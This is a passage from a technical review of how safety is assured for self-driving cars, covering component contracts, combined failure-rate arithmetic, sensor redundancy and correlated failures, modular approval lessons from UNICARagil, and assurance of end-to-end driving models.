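The largest problem they set aside is perception, since they assume a separate module supplies an accurate map with the position and speed of every relevant vehicle. They also assume all drivers obey the traffic rules, and they leave U-turns, parking and detailed control of the car's path to later work. As of 2024, they had not yet tried the method in a simulator.

The four conditions, which Bozga and Sifakis call "mild", can fail when fog shortens the car's view or city junctions are very close together. The theorem is still a useful contract for planning because it states exactly what planning needs from perception and from other drivers, but it provides no evidence that either will meet those requirements.

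### Contracts that depend on each other

In the crate example, the reasoning goes in one direction, from perception to braking. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes the simplest proof rule for two elements, which allows only one-way reasoning. But elements of a car often depend on each other.

Suppose perception measures distances accurately as long as the car doesn't brake sharply, because sharp braking tilts the camera. Planning avoids sharp braking as long as the distances are accurate. Sharp braking can then cause a wrong distance measurement, which causes more sharp braking, without violating either contract. The two contracts therefore don't prove that the distances are always accurate and the braking is always gentle.

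Engineers can avoid this circle by making the order of events explicit. Suppose accurate distances in one loop depend only on gentle braking in the loop before, and gentle braking depends only on accurate distances in the same loop. If the distances are accurate in the first loop, the braking is gentle in that loop, so the distances are accurate in the second, and so on. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses this kind of induction for two controllers that rely on each other. This requires a separate proof that both can start correctly. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) applies a similar idea to computer networks by including time as a variable in the properties it proves.

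*Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022) gives an example in which a central coordinator assigns each vehicle its free space. Each vehicle guarantees that it will stay in its space if it could brake within that space at the start of the cycle. The coordinator guarantees that the new spaces won't overlap if the old ones didn't and every vehicle stayed in its own. The vehicles and the coordinator rely on each other, but the argument is sound because each relies only on what the other has already done. The paper also adds contracts that prevent the vehicles from all remaining at a standstill.

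Induction fails if a single step fails. If a pothole jolts the camera once, the two contracts about sharp braking do not guarantee that the car will recover.

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* warns that such dependencies are becoming more common. Researchers increasingly want a car's predictions about other drivers and its own plan to take account of each other. The loop as a whole may then behave badly even if every value passed between two elements is permissible. The paper concludes that safeguarding each module separately reaches its limits here.

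### Adding tests to the proofs

Nobody can prove that a perception network detects every crate, so a contract for perception usually holds only with some probability. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets engineers support a contract with a machine-checked proof, simulated tests, or an outside assumption such as a sensor manufacturer's specification. The tool turns each piece of evidence into a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, with a stated confidence in that bound.

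If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, even if their failures are related. The tool also multiplies the two confidences, which is valid only if the evidence for one contract is independent of the evidence for the other.

Vin and colleagues tried this on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking, driving behind another vehicle. The car has three distance sensors. The manufacturer guarantees the radar's accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The perception system reports the median of the three distances. If the radar and the laser are both within the permitted error, the median must be too, however wrong the camera is.

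A proof that the car keeps its distance covers the 35% of cases in which both guarantees apply, so the researchers spent all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could show with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Ordinary testing over all the cases reached only 91.55% in the same time, a figure the combined method had passed within 15 minutes.

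Their second example was a drone flying along a wall in wind. Proof covered 53% of the scenes. After eight hours, the combined method gave a lower bound of 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing alone, both at 99.9% confidence. This roughly halved the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence, from 0.39% to 0.19%. The two examples were about equally complex, but the researchers took a long time to write the car's proofs by hand, while Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes.

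These results demonstrate the method, but the bounds are far too low for a real car. A bound of 94.59% allows a failure in about one case in 18. More testing couldn't raise the bound for the whole car above 99%, because the researchers assumed only a 99% probability that full braking slows the car as required. Their simulated camera adds random noise to the true distance instead of using a trained perception network. The bounds also apply only to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave its differences from the real world to future work.

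### Who checks the assumptions

A proof applies to a real car only if its assumptions hold for that car and the road it is on. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 on control, verification and run-time checks. They found that researchers rarely state assumptions precisely enough to test. Papers often left assumptions about sensing and perception vague and rarely stated those about neural networks at all, though the braking proof depends most on these two kinds.

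Some of the braking car's assumptions are easy to check. The developer can measure the braking rate on a test track, and the car can check its own speed and detect rain. Checking the 2-metre error bound on the road is much harder, because that requires knowing the true distance. The car can compare the camera with the radar, but that won't reveal an error they share.

In their October 2026 research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose monitoring contract assumptions at run time. They accept that some properties can't be monitored, because they involve hidden physical states or future behaviour, or take too long to compute.

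Under the agenda, engineers verify the interfaces between elements as well as the contracts. This includes checking the units, coordinate systems and uncertainty of the data that passes between elements. Suppose perception measures distance from a camera 2 metres behind the front bumper, while the braking element is designed for distance from the bumper. Both contracts use the word "distance", and each element may pass its own tests, but in the worst case the car hits the crate at about 4 metres per second.

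A network's output has to be transformed into something the planning software can use, such as a list of objects. If the software that builds the list drops a pedestrian because the network's confidence was slightly too low, the planning software still receives a valid list, but the proof about planning then applies to a road without that pedestrian. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues say that a developer can avoid rechecking the whole system after an update only if the new element meets the same contracts, interface requirements and transformation properties as the old one.

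They consider how to combine proofs, test statistics and road data into a claim about the whole system an open problem, and oppose reducing this evidence to a single confidence score. ScenicProver produces a single probability, but also prints a tree of the proofs, tests and assumptions behind it. A regulator would need that tree because if the laser manufacturer's guarantee turned out to be wrong, the 94.59% probability would no longer be justified, however many simulations the developer had run.

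## Combining failure rates of separate elements

An element of a car may almost always meet its contract but occasionally fail, so engineers need to know how often those failures will cause a crash. One way is to measure each element's failure rate and combine the rates by arithmetic. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) does this for a car much like the one that braked for the crate. The car drives at constant speed on a straight road and has to stop for stationary objects.

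### One object every 100 kilometres

The target is fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres. Suppose a survey of the roads shows that the car will meet fewer than 0.01 objects per kilometre, and tests show that perception misses fewer than one object in 1,000. The car then has fewer than

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 collisions per kilometre,

which meets the target.

Either limit could be too low, because each comes from a limited sample. If the survey method and the perception test each give too low a limit 2.5% of the time, the chance that at least one limit is too low is at most 5%, the sum of the two, as with the failure probabilities of two contracts. The developer can therefore claim the result with 95% confidence.

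The perception system has several chances to detect each object. The car brakes as soon as the system detects the object within a set distance in one camera frame, so it crashes only if detection fails in every frame on the approach. Suppose there are five such frames, with failure probabilities of 3%, 2%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%. Multiplying these gives a miss rate of 3 in 100 billion, which is far too low because all five frames show the same object in the same light. A grey crate that blends into the road in one frame will probably blend into it in the next.

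Vaicenavicius and colleagues know little about how the frames depend on each other, so they assume the worst case. The five frames can't all fail together more often than the best one fails, so the miss rate is at most 0.1%, however the failures are related. The developer has to measure only that one frame, but must choose it in advance, because a frame may have the lowest measured rate by chance. To prove that a car is unsafe, they instead assume that the frames fail independently. If the car doesn't meet its target even under that assumption, it is almost certainly unsafe, since real frames tend to fail together.

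Multiplying the object rate by the miss rate also requires the test objects to be as hard to detect as those on the road. Suppose storms make up 5% of the driving but bring down so many branches that half of all objects appear during storms. Perception misses 1% of objects in storms and 0.01% at other times. A developer who stages 5% of the test approaches in storms will measure a miss rate of about 0.06%, well within the limit. On the road the rate will be about 0.5%, and the car will have five times as many collisions as the target allows.

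The example is deliberately simple, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues don't claim that it is realistic. For instance, they treat unnecessary braking as harmless, though a real car could be hit from behind. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how ISO 21448 handles this in an example of an emergency braking system. That example sets a separate target for unnecessary braking, derived from how often human drivers have rear-end collisions, so the developer has to do a second calculation using separate data.

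### Where the saving comes from

Proving the same target directly takes about 300,000 kilometres without a collision by the mileage formula, and the car meets at most about 3,000 objects over that distance. The perception test takes 3,000 faultless approaches at 95% confidence, or about 3,700 at the 97.5% needed to allow for errors in the survey. Testing perception alone therefore takes at least as many encounters as testing the whole car.

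Proving the object rate and the miss rate separately can require many more encounters with objects than testing the collision rate directly. For a target of one collision per million kilometres, at 90% confidence, Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume that the true object rate and the true miss rate are each half of what the developer has to prove. An 80% chance of proving each one then requires 15,922 approaches to objects and about 26,500 kilometres of road survey. On the same assumptions, a direct test with at least an 80% chance of success would require about 5.3 million kilometres of driving, but the car would meet only about 2,700 objects. The direct test needs fewer encounters because the two safety margins multiply, which makes the true collision rate a quarter of the target.

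The element test is still much quicker. A team on a test track can stage an approach in minutes, while a car on these roads would drive 2,000 kilometres on average before meeting the next object.

The developer can also reuse the data. If the perception network is retrained, the road survey is still valid, and for the first target the developer needs another 3,700 approaches instead of another 300,000 kilometres. If the car moves to a region with more debris of the same kinds, the developer only has to repeat the survey. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest that the limits on perception's distance errors could also be reused for another function, such as adaptive cruise control.

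### Two systems that have to fail together

Redundancy could also reduce the number of encounters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want dangerous sensing mistakes to happen less than once in a billion hours. Proving that rate directly at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours. They propose building several sensing systems on different technologies and testing each one separately.

Take two such systems, each of which fails in about 3 out of every 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is

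(3 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 10⁻⁹,

which meets the target. Proving the rate for one system takes about 100,000 hours without a failure, and the developer can run both systems on the same recordings. The saving is 30,000-fold.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use three systems and a majority vote. A car that braked whenever either of two systems reported an obstacle would rarely miss one, but it would brake for the false alarms of both. With a two-out-of-three vote, an error by one system alone cannot make the car miss a real obstacle or brake for a false one. They also allow for some dependence by assuming that two systems fail together at most *c* times as often as independent ones would. If each system has a probability *p* of missing a danger and the same probability of reporting a false one, the probability that the vote is wrong is at most 6*cp*². If *c* is small, data sets of around 100,000 hours are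 enough.

But *c* can easily be large. In the earlier example of two systems, if 1% of each system's failures have a cause that makes the other fail too, such as spray from a lorry, both fail together in at least 0.01 × 3 × 10⁻⁵ = 3 × 10⁻⁷ of all hours. That is 300 times the target, and *c* is over 300. If the shared 1% can't be removed, each system must fail no more than once in 10 million hours to meet the target. Proving that takes 30 million hours, which reduces the saving from 30,000-fold to 100-fold.

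A common-cause failure occurs when one condition makes several sensors fail together. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons for expecting few of these. Radar works in bad weather but can misread metal objects, while a camera handles metal objects better but works less well in bad weather. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with a laser, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that aren't there. These count as different mistakes when the sensors' results are put to a vote, and the lidar's false alarms would make the car slow down anyway. Their reasoning is plausible, but they offer no measurements, and physical reasoning alone can't show that fewer than 1% of failures are shared.

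### BMW's traffic-jam system

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method BMW used for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

They introduce the method with a simplified example. A camera, a lidar and a radar each face the same 1,000 pedestrian encounters and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. A sensor that has missed nobody so far may still miss the next person, so they estimate each miss rate as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), which gives about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, so it fails when two of them miss:

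(0.001 × 0.002) + (0.001 × 0.003) + (0.002 × 0.003) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Getting the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 stops without a failure. Werling and colleagues therefore put the reduction in testing at 100-fold.

If no two sensors missed the same pedestrian, then the vote was right all 1,000 times, and the same formula gives it a failure rate of 0.1%. The data don't support a lower rate. The further reduction by a factor of about 90 comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently.

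Werling and colleagues present this as a first analysis, and their full method models dependence. It uses a Bayesian network, which links variables with arrows, much like the causal model of the braking car. Rain has arrows to both detection distance and road friction, so the model includes the car's tendency to detect obstacles late on the same days that it needs longer to stop. Engineers can estimate the effect behind each set of arrows from a separate, fairly small data set. The fault tree for the braking car treated the two sensors as independent, and a network that included rain would have corrected that error.

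BMW's engineers build one network for each hazardous scenario. Specialists list whatever might affect each sensor, and testers vary those factors on a track to find which ones matter. Data from customers' cars show how often the factors occur and in what combinations. A simulation then draws many random encounters from the network. For each encounter, it calculates when the second of the three sensors detects the obstacle, how fast the car is going if it hits the obstacle, and how likely an injury is.

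In one illustrative case, another vehicle partly blocks the lane. The simulated rate of injuries above a chosen severity was about one per million hours, roughly ten times the rate allowed for the whole system. High speed caused most of the risk, partly because all three sensors detected the vehicle later. The solution was to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. Counting crashes would have revealed the problem but not this solution.

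The method still assumes that the sensors fail independently once the conditions in the network are fixed. BMW tries to make this true by using three kinds of sensor and training each one's network on separate data. But Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. If both missed the crate, a two-out-of-three vote would overrule a camera that had correctly detected it. They address this by measuring each sensor's performance on stationary objects separately, which works because the problem was already known. Standard statistical models of dependent failures exist for shared causes that nobody has identified, but Werling and colleagues say the strength of the dependence is hard to estimate from such rare failures.

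### How closely related are the failures?

The longest record comes from conventional software. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, review experiments in which different people wrote programs for the same task, including a NASA-funded study from 1986 and a programming competition with many thousands of entrants. On average, using two or more different programs made failures 10 to 100 times rarer, which is usually a much smaller improvement than if the programs failed independently. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so people working separately make similar mistakes on them.

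With a gain of that size, the two sensing systems above would still fail together too often, by a factor of 300 to 3,000. Bloomfield and colleagues still recommend diversity, since even a tenfold reduction is worth having, but they warn developers not to assume that failures are independent. Sensors that work on different physical principles might do better than programs that all receive the same input.

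*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured the correlation between the errors of small image-recognition networks. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the networks always fail on the same images. If two networks each fail with a small probability *p* and the correlation is ρ, they fail together with probability of about ρ*p* + *p*². A correlation of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as the 1% of shared failures above, and limits the saving to about 100-fold.

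| Networks compared | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| Handwritten letters, same training data | 0.71 |
| Handwritten letters, separate training data | 0.57 to 0.58 |
| Small photographs, same training data | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Small photographs, separate training data | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Three-dimensional digits, each network with a different view | about 0.25 |

Separate training data reduced the correlation somewhat, while a different network design made almost no difference. The letter-reading networks trained on separate data were each wrong on about 10% of the letters. If their errors were independent, two networks would both be wrong on about 1% of the letters, but a correlation of 0.58 raises this to more than 6%. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried training two networks to make different mistakes. This brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about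 72%.

The different views of a digit, which helped most, are the closest thing in these experiments to different sensors. They are still a poor substitute for a camera and a radar, and Gottschalk and colleagues say that the results don't carry over directly. The networks were also simple and failed often, and the rare failures of a good perception system could be either more or less closely related. The experiments do establish that separate data and separate designs aren't enough to make two networks independent. Even the lowest correlation measured would save no more than a factor of about ten.

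### Testing for independence

Running both systems and counting how often they fail together could easily miss shared failures. Suppose the developer does this for the 100,000 hours that the redundancy argument calls for, and that 1% of failures are shared. The expected number of joint failures is 100,000 × 3 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.03, so there is a 97% chance of seeing none, even though the pair misses its target by a factor of 300.

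Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that showing the correlation is low enough would take about as much data as the direct test of the whole system that redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary.

Developers can learn more from each hour of testing by choosing conditions where joint failures are likely. Suppose a camera and a lidar both miss the same 20 out of 1,000 crates staged in dense fog, and one real encounter in 1,000 happens in such fog. Joint failures in fog then occur in 2 out of every 100,000 encounters. Developers can find this dependence with 1,000 staged approaches, while ordinary driving might not reveal it for years. Werling and colleagues advise keeping even a weak factor in the network if it affects more than one sensor, because it may greatly affect the joint failure rate.

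Late detections are also useful, because they are much more common than complete misses. If the camera and the radar tend to be late for the same objects, even after engineers account for speed, rain and other known factors, the delays probably share a cause that is missing from the model. Werling and colleagues found this kind of leftover correlation between the position and speed errors of a single camera system, and they recommend including it in the model. Extending conclusions from late detections to complete misses requires the further assumption that both follow the same pattern.

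Tests like these can disprove independence with little effort, but passing them doesn't prove it to the level the redundancy argument requires. Betschinske and colleagues, whose study was funded by the car supplier Continental, looked at many ways of reducing road tests under ISO 21448. They found that every one had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

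Updates can make the problem worse. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that recognises attacks in computer traffic, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But of the 170,603 test cases, it got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. If retraining a car's camera network had a similar effect, the newly missed objects could be ones that the lidar also misses. The car could then be more likely to hit something even though the camera network's failure rate had fallen. Bloomfield and colleagues haven't tested this on a vehicle, but their results don't rule it out.

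## When the elements cannot be separated

Contracts and combined failure rates could both let a developer avoid retesting the whole car after every change. Klamann and Winner, two engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, describe the extreme version of this idea, which they call modular safety approval. Assessors approve each element, or module, by itself, and nobody tests the complete vehicle. A supplier could then sell the same approved perception system to several car makers.

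In the car industry, ISO 26262 recommends tests at every level but requires the final safety validation to be done on the whole vehicle. One reason is that engineers lack an established process for supervising how a module is developed. The standard is unclear about how to divide a system's properties among its parts, and engineers often do it by intuition, then rely on tests of the assembled system to expose mistakes.

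### How the division goes wrong

Klamann and Winner used a fault tree to look for these mistakes. Its top event is a module receiving an approval it should not have. All the gates are OR gates, so a single mistake is enough to cause it. Many of their examples come from UNICARagil, a project in which eight German universities and several companies built four automated vehicles around a new modular design.

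A module can meet its specification and still make the vehicle unsafe if the specification is wrong or a necessary function is missing. In UNICARagil, the software that planned the vehicle's path used cameras to locate the vehicle, while the controller that followed the path used satellite positioning, wheel rotation and motion sensors. When the two positions differed, the controller would correct for an error that did not exist. Neither module was faulty, but the design needed an extra function to remove the offset.

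A function can also be present but badly specified, like the braking requirement that covered only dry roads, or modules may interpret the same value differently. The UNICARagil team found inconsistent definitions of the yaw angle, the direction the vehicle is facing. If one module measures it anticlockwise from east and another clockwise from north, a value of 30 degrees is valid in both but refers to directions 30 degrees apart.

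Modules can even interfere with each other without exchanging any information. For example, the cabin lighting might share a data cable with the brakes. A fault that makes the lighting module flood the cable with messages is harmless to the lighting, but it could stop a brake command from getting through.

Other mistakes are in the tests. A test bench has to simulate everything around the module, including the other modules, and the simulation may be wrong. Connecting the real neighbouring module doesn't solve this, because the approval may then depend on that module's version.

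Testers may also be unable to judge the result, because a planner normally outputs only a path. If the path ends at a stop line, the planner may have recognised the stop sign or stopped for a pedestrian standing there.

Finally, testers may choose the wrong cases. For example, they might test a planner with walls but not hedges because a car can't drive through either. But a pedestrian can step through a gap in a hedge, and a learned planner may detect the difference from other information even if it isn't given the type of obstacle.

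The UNICARagil team made a mistake of this kind with the controller that keeps the vehicle on its planned path. Experts expected high sideways acceleration to be the hardest condition, so the testers simulated driving in circles of different sizes. The vehicle strayed farthest from its path where it entered the circle from a straight line. Yaw acceleration, meaning how suddenly the vehicle starts to turn, mattered more than sideways acceleration, but nobody had listed it as relevant.

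### Seven rules

Klamann and Winner derived seven rules from the mistakes. They wrote the rules for modular approval, but they are reasonable requirements for any method that assesses elements separately, including contracts and combined failure rates.

| Rule | Example of what it should prevent |
|---|---|
| The modules' functions together meet every requirement for the whole system, and engineers can trace each requirement in both directions | The missing offset correction |
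| Each interface description covers meaning, permitted values, timing, possible sequences and possible failures | The two definitions of yaw angle |
| The design documents list every condition each module can be in | A planner that has no response when perception restarts |
| Engineers analyse how modules could interfere with each other | The flooded data cable |
| The boundaries between modules allow a test bench to imitate the neighbours and surroundings realistically | A perception test with unrealistic camera images |
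| The boundaries allow testers to judge the output against pass-or-fail criteria | The planner that stops for an unknown reason |
| Engineers can trace information about each module to the whole system and back | The circle tests that varied the wrong quantity |

Two of these rules concern where engineers draw the boundaries, so engineers must consider testing before they fix the design. Checking that somebody has traced a requirement is also much easier than checking that the result is sufficient. Klamann and Winner acknowledge that some of the rules can't be verified directly.

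### Trying it on real vehicles

After the rules, they introduced a fuller way of describing an interface, called S2I2, which covers syntax, semantics, influencing factors and impacts. If perception sends planning the distance to an object, the syntax might be a number in metres and the semantics "from the front bumper to the nearest point of the object". Fog would be an influencing factor, and late braking would be the impact of a value that is too high.

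Klamann's doctoral thesis, *Ansätze für eine modulare Absicherung hochautomatisierter Fahrzeuge* (2024), examined whether this would have helped UNICARagil. It lists 17 failures from tests of single modules and of several modules together. In one, the vehicle drove about two metres to the side of its intended lane because the map and the planner used different reference systems. In another, which occurred in simulation, the vehicle braked to a standstill for objects approaching from behind because the software considered their distance but not their position.

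Klamann concludes that a full interface description could have prevented 15 of the 17 failures or exposed them in module tests. This is encouraging, but he matched the failures to the description after he knew what had gone wrong. He acknowledges this bias and that engineers may fill in a description incorrectly even when it covers the right information. A better test would be to complete the descriptions first and then count the failures that still appear during integration. The vehicles' main perception system was also not yet active in these tests. Klamann expected adding it to reveal little new, which seems optimistic given how hard it is to specify learned perception.

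Some parts could not be separated even in a vehicle designed to be modular. The planner could be sensitive to small changes in the perception output, and the team had neither valid sensor models to simulate those changes nor a measure of which perception errors mattered for planning. Klamann therefore says that perception and planning must be tested together. Decision-making and path generation became a single module because testers could not assess the decisions separately.

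Later work has addressed narrower problems. Experts can hardly show that an interface description they have written is complete, so *Towards a Data-Based Interface Definition to Support a Modular Safety Approval* (2024) derives part of the description from data. Its trial was a proof of concept in a simulator, with a reduced operational design domain.

People also have to agree on what to describe. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, report on autotech.agil, which developed the UNICARagil vehicles further. Communication between teams remained a central challenge, and the teams often didn't know who needed which information. For example, safety engineers might want to know the probability that perception is missing a pedestrian at a given moment. Nobody can measure that while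 the vehicle is driving, so the perception experts have to suggest substitutes, such as the network's uncertainty or the weather. Schubert and colleagues propose a process for settling such questions, with defined roles that include a coordinator.

### Behaviour that only appears in combination

Both of the failures that S2I2 alone would not have caught came from combinations of events. In one, the demand for braking fell at the same time as the parking brake was released. The software classified the sensor readings as implausible and switched to a failure mode, and the main hydraulic brake could no longer be applied. Each change was harmless by itself, and nobody had considered the two together.

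Klamann points out that existing test methods can find such cases by covering combinations systematically. For twenty conditions that are each present or absent, eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any two of them. This works well when engineers know the conditions and two of them are enough to cause the failure. It gives much less assurance about failures that require four or five conditions, or conditions occurring in a particular order.

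Another UNICARagil test involved three functions. With the vehicle on a lifting platform, testers demanded acceleration and hydraulic braking at the same time, and the wheels didn't stop. The engineers had not specified that braking should cut the power to the motors, because the brakes were stronger than the motors. But with the wheels off the ground, only their own inertia resisted the brakes. This triggered the anti-lock system, which reduced the braking. Klamann thinks a better description of influencing factors would have exposed the problem, provided somebody had thought to include the anti-lock system's behaviour.

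Traffic creates interactions that are harder to list. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* describes two ways a car can predict what other drivers will do. If the predictions include how drivers will respond to the car's own plan, the car tends to drive more aggressively, because its plan relies on them to make room. If the predictions ignore the plan, the car tends to drive more passively. A tester can't decide which kind of prediction is better without seeing how the planner uses it.

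### When errors feed back

In a moving car, one element's error also changes the inputs that the others receive next. Suppose a car is trying to stay in the middle of its lane. In every loop, small errors push it 5 centimetres to the left, and the car's response to its existing offset multiplies that offset by a factor *g*:

new offset = *g* × old offset + 5 cm

If the car corrects a fifth of the offset in each loop, *g* is 0.8 and the offset levels off at 5/(1 − 0.8), or 25 centimetres. But perception may be unreliable away from the middle of the lane, because the training data contain few images from there. If the car then steers slightly the wrong way, so that *g* is 1.1, the offset reaches 2.9 metres after 20 loops, which take two seconds.

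The new error in each loop is 5 centimetres for both cars, so measuring it can't distinguish the safe car from the dangerous one. The cars differ in *g*, which depends on perception, planning, steering and tyres together.

Learned driving systems are especially prone to this. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that a system that departs from what human drivers do may enter situations that are rare in its training data. Its errors can then compound until it leaves its route or crashes.

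Tests that replay recorded drives miss the problem because the recording follows the human driver's path whatever the software outputs. These tests are open-loop, meaning that the software's output has no effect on its later inputs. In a closed-loop test, the software steers the vehicle, either on a road or in a simulator. UNICARagil's planner needed closed-loop tests with the real controller because how the controller followed one path affected where the planner had to start the next.

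Developers can reduce the danger by adding off-centre positions to the training data and the perception tests. But to choose the range of positions, they need to know how far the complete car might drift.

### Removing the interfaces

End-to-end models have become popular partly because interfaces between separate elements also make cars drive worse. Perception may pass planning only an object's type and a box around it, which leaves out details such as a pedestrian looking at her phone. Developers may also improve perception by a measure that has little to do with driving, such as the share of all objects detected, even though missing a distant parked car matters much less than missing a nearby child.

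*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of end-to-end model. A monolithic model has no intermediate tasks, while a modular end-to-end model is designed to keep some of the advantages of separate modules. UniAD, an influential modular model from 2023, has recognisable parts for detecting objects, mapping the road and predicting traffic, but its developers organised all of them around the final plan.

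The internal parts of such a model can depend on each other's errors, although they are easy to mistake for the elements of a conventional car. Suppose perception reports that the crate is 40 metres away when it is really 44 metres away. If the parts are trained together, planning may learn to start braking at a reported 40 metres, which leaves just enough room because the car needs 43 metres to stop. If an engineer later corrects the error in perception, planning will still start braking at a reported 40 metres. The crate will then really be 40 metres away, and the car will hit it at about 6 metres per second. The correction makes the car more dangerous because planning relied on an error that was not in any interface description.

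Guan and colleagues warn that when a unified model drives well, it can be unclear which part is responsible, and that failures can be harder to trace than in a modular car. Joint training can also reward shortcuts. Human drivers mostly continue at about their present speed, so a model can do well on recorded drives by relying too much on its own speed and too little on the images. Such a model could fail to brake and crash when a crate appears in its path.

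### Which kind drives more safely?

The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 can't settle this. Waymo has the best road record, but that record doesn't isolate the effect of having interfaces between elements, because companies also differ in their sensors, maps and the streets they use. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the need for several kinds of sensor as its first lesson and says that cameras aren't enough. If a company that relied on cameras had more crashes, the cause could be the cameras rather than the software design.

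The British company Wayve uses a single neural network for the whole driving task. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports that Wayve has raised $2.8 billion, which shows that investors take the approach seriously but is not evidence that it is safe. The IIHS comparison can't be used to assess Wayve's safety, because it had mileage only for Waymo.

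Published research on end-to-end driving contains little evidence from real roads. A survey by Guan and colleagues lists the evidence for 20 representative end-to-end methods and sets of benchmark entries. Only PilotNet, from 2016, has been demonstrated on real roads. Eight others have closed-loop results from a simulator, and most of the rest have been assessed mainly on recorded data. The survey left out commercial systems whose makers had published too little detail, so it doesn't show what companies know privately.

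Simulator scores can also mislead. Guan and colleagues cite Fail2Drive, a benchmark that pairs ordinary situations with altered versions, where strong models can do much worse on the altered ones. In a narrative review, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, Kapse (2026) notes that the field has no standard benchmark for comparing the two designs fairly.

For now, a modular design has a clearer advantage in assurance than in how well the car drives, because engineers can inspect what passes between its elements, though this doesn't establish that the whole car is safe.

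### Looking inside the model

An end-to-end developer can keep some of that advantage by choosing what the model outputs. Guan and colleagues prefer a planned path to direct steering and throttle commands, because engineers can check a path for collisions and for leaving the road before the car follows it. The effect of a steering command depends on the car's speed and the controller.

An auxiliary task further back in the model may help only during training. A developer might train the model to draw a map of free space and then remove that output before release. If the output stays, engineers can inspect it on the road, but this requires extra computing time and calibration. *UniSTPA* (2025) uses this kind of internal structure for hazard analysis. It extends STPA across five phases, from gathering information to deployment, to find unsafe control actions within and between a model's perception,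 prediction and planning.

An internal output is useful evidence only if it influences the plan. The model may correctly mark the crate on its map and still drive towards it, because the plan depends on other information in the network. Engineers can test for this by removing the crate from the internal representation and checking whether the path changes. Written explanations have the same weakness. Guan and colleagues list mismatches between explanation and action among the risks of models that reason in language.

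Developers can also put a safety check outside the model. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report in a Japanese business magazine, describes an NVIDIA design in which a conventional driving system runs beside the learned one. Each system proposes a path, and an arbitration layer chooses between them in real time.

This gives engineers a boundary they can describe and test, but it moves part of the problem to the second system, which needs its own perception. UNICARagil had a comparable fallback, a "safe halt" module with its own sensors. Klamann found that this module, too, could be sensitive to changes in its sensors' output, so the module and its sensors had to be tested together. If the check shares sensors with the main system, one bad image may also cause both to fail.

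### Dividing by situation

A safety case can be divided by what the car does instead of by which part does it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) does this for SimLingo, an experimental model that drives from camera images and accepts instructions in ordinary language. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it.

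Yu and colleagues analysed nine driving situations, including junctions, overtaking and reversing, and wrote two reusable argument patterns. The first supports the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions in each situation, and the second supports the claim that it accepts safe ones. The second is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. They also had to extend the usual hazard analysis, which lists only harmful events, to include safe instructions and their expected results.

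This structure gives testers a manageable list of things to demonstrate without examining the network's internals. But the nine branches of the argument all concern the same network. If a developer retrains it to reverse more carefully, its behaviour when overtaking may change too, so the developer can't assume the old evidence about overtaking still holds. The situations also overlap, since a car may be told to change lanes while slowing down at a junction. So far, the patterns have been applied to a car in a simulator, and Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to later work.

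### Dividing by data and process

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) divides the safety case for Wayve's end-to-end system according to how people develop the system. One of the researchers works for Wayve. They use Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases that requires engineers to record objections, called defeaters, to their own argument and either answer them or accept them as remaining risks.

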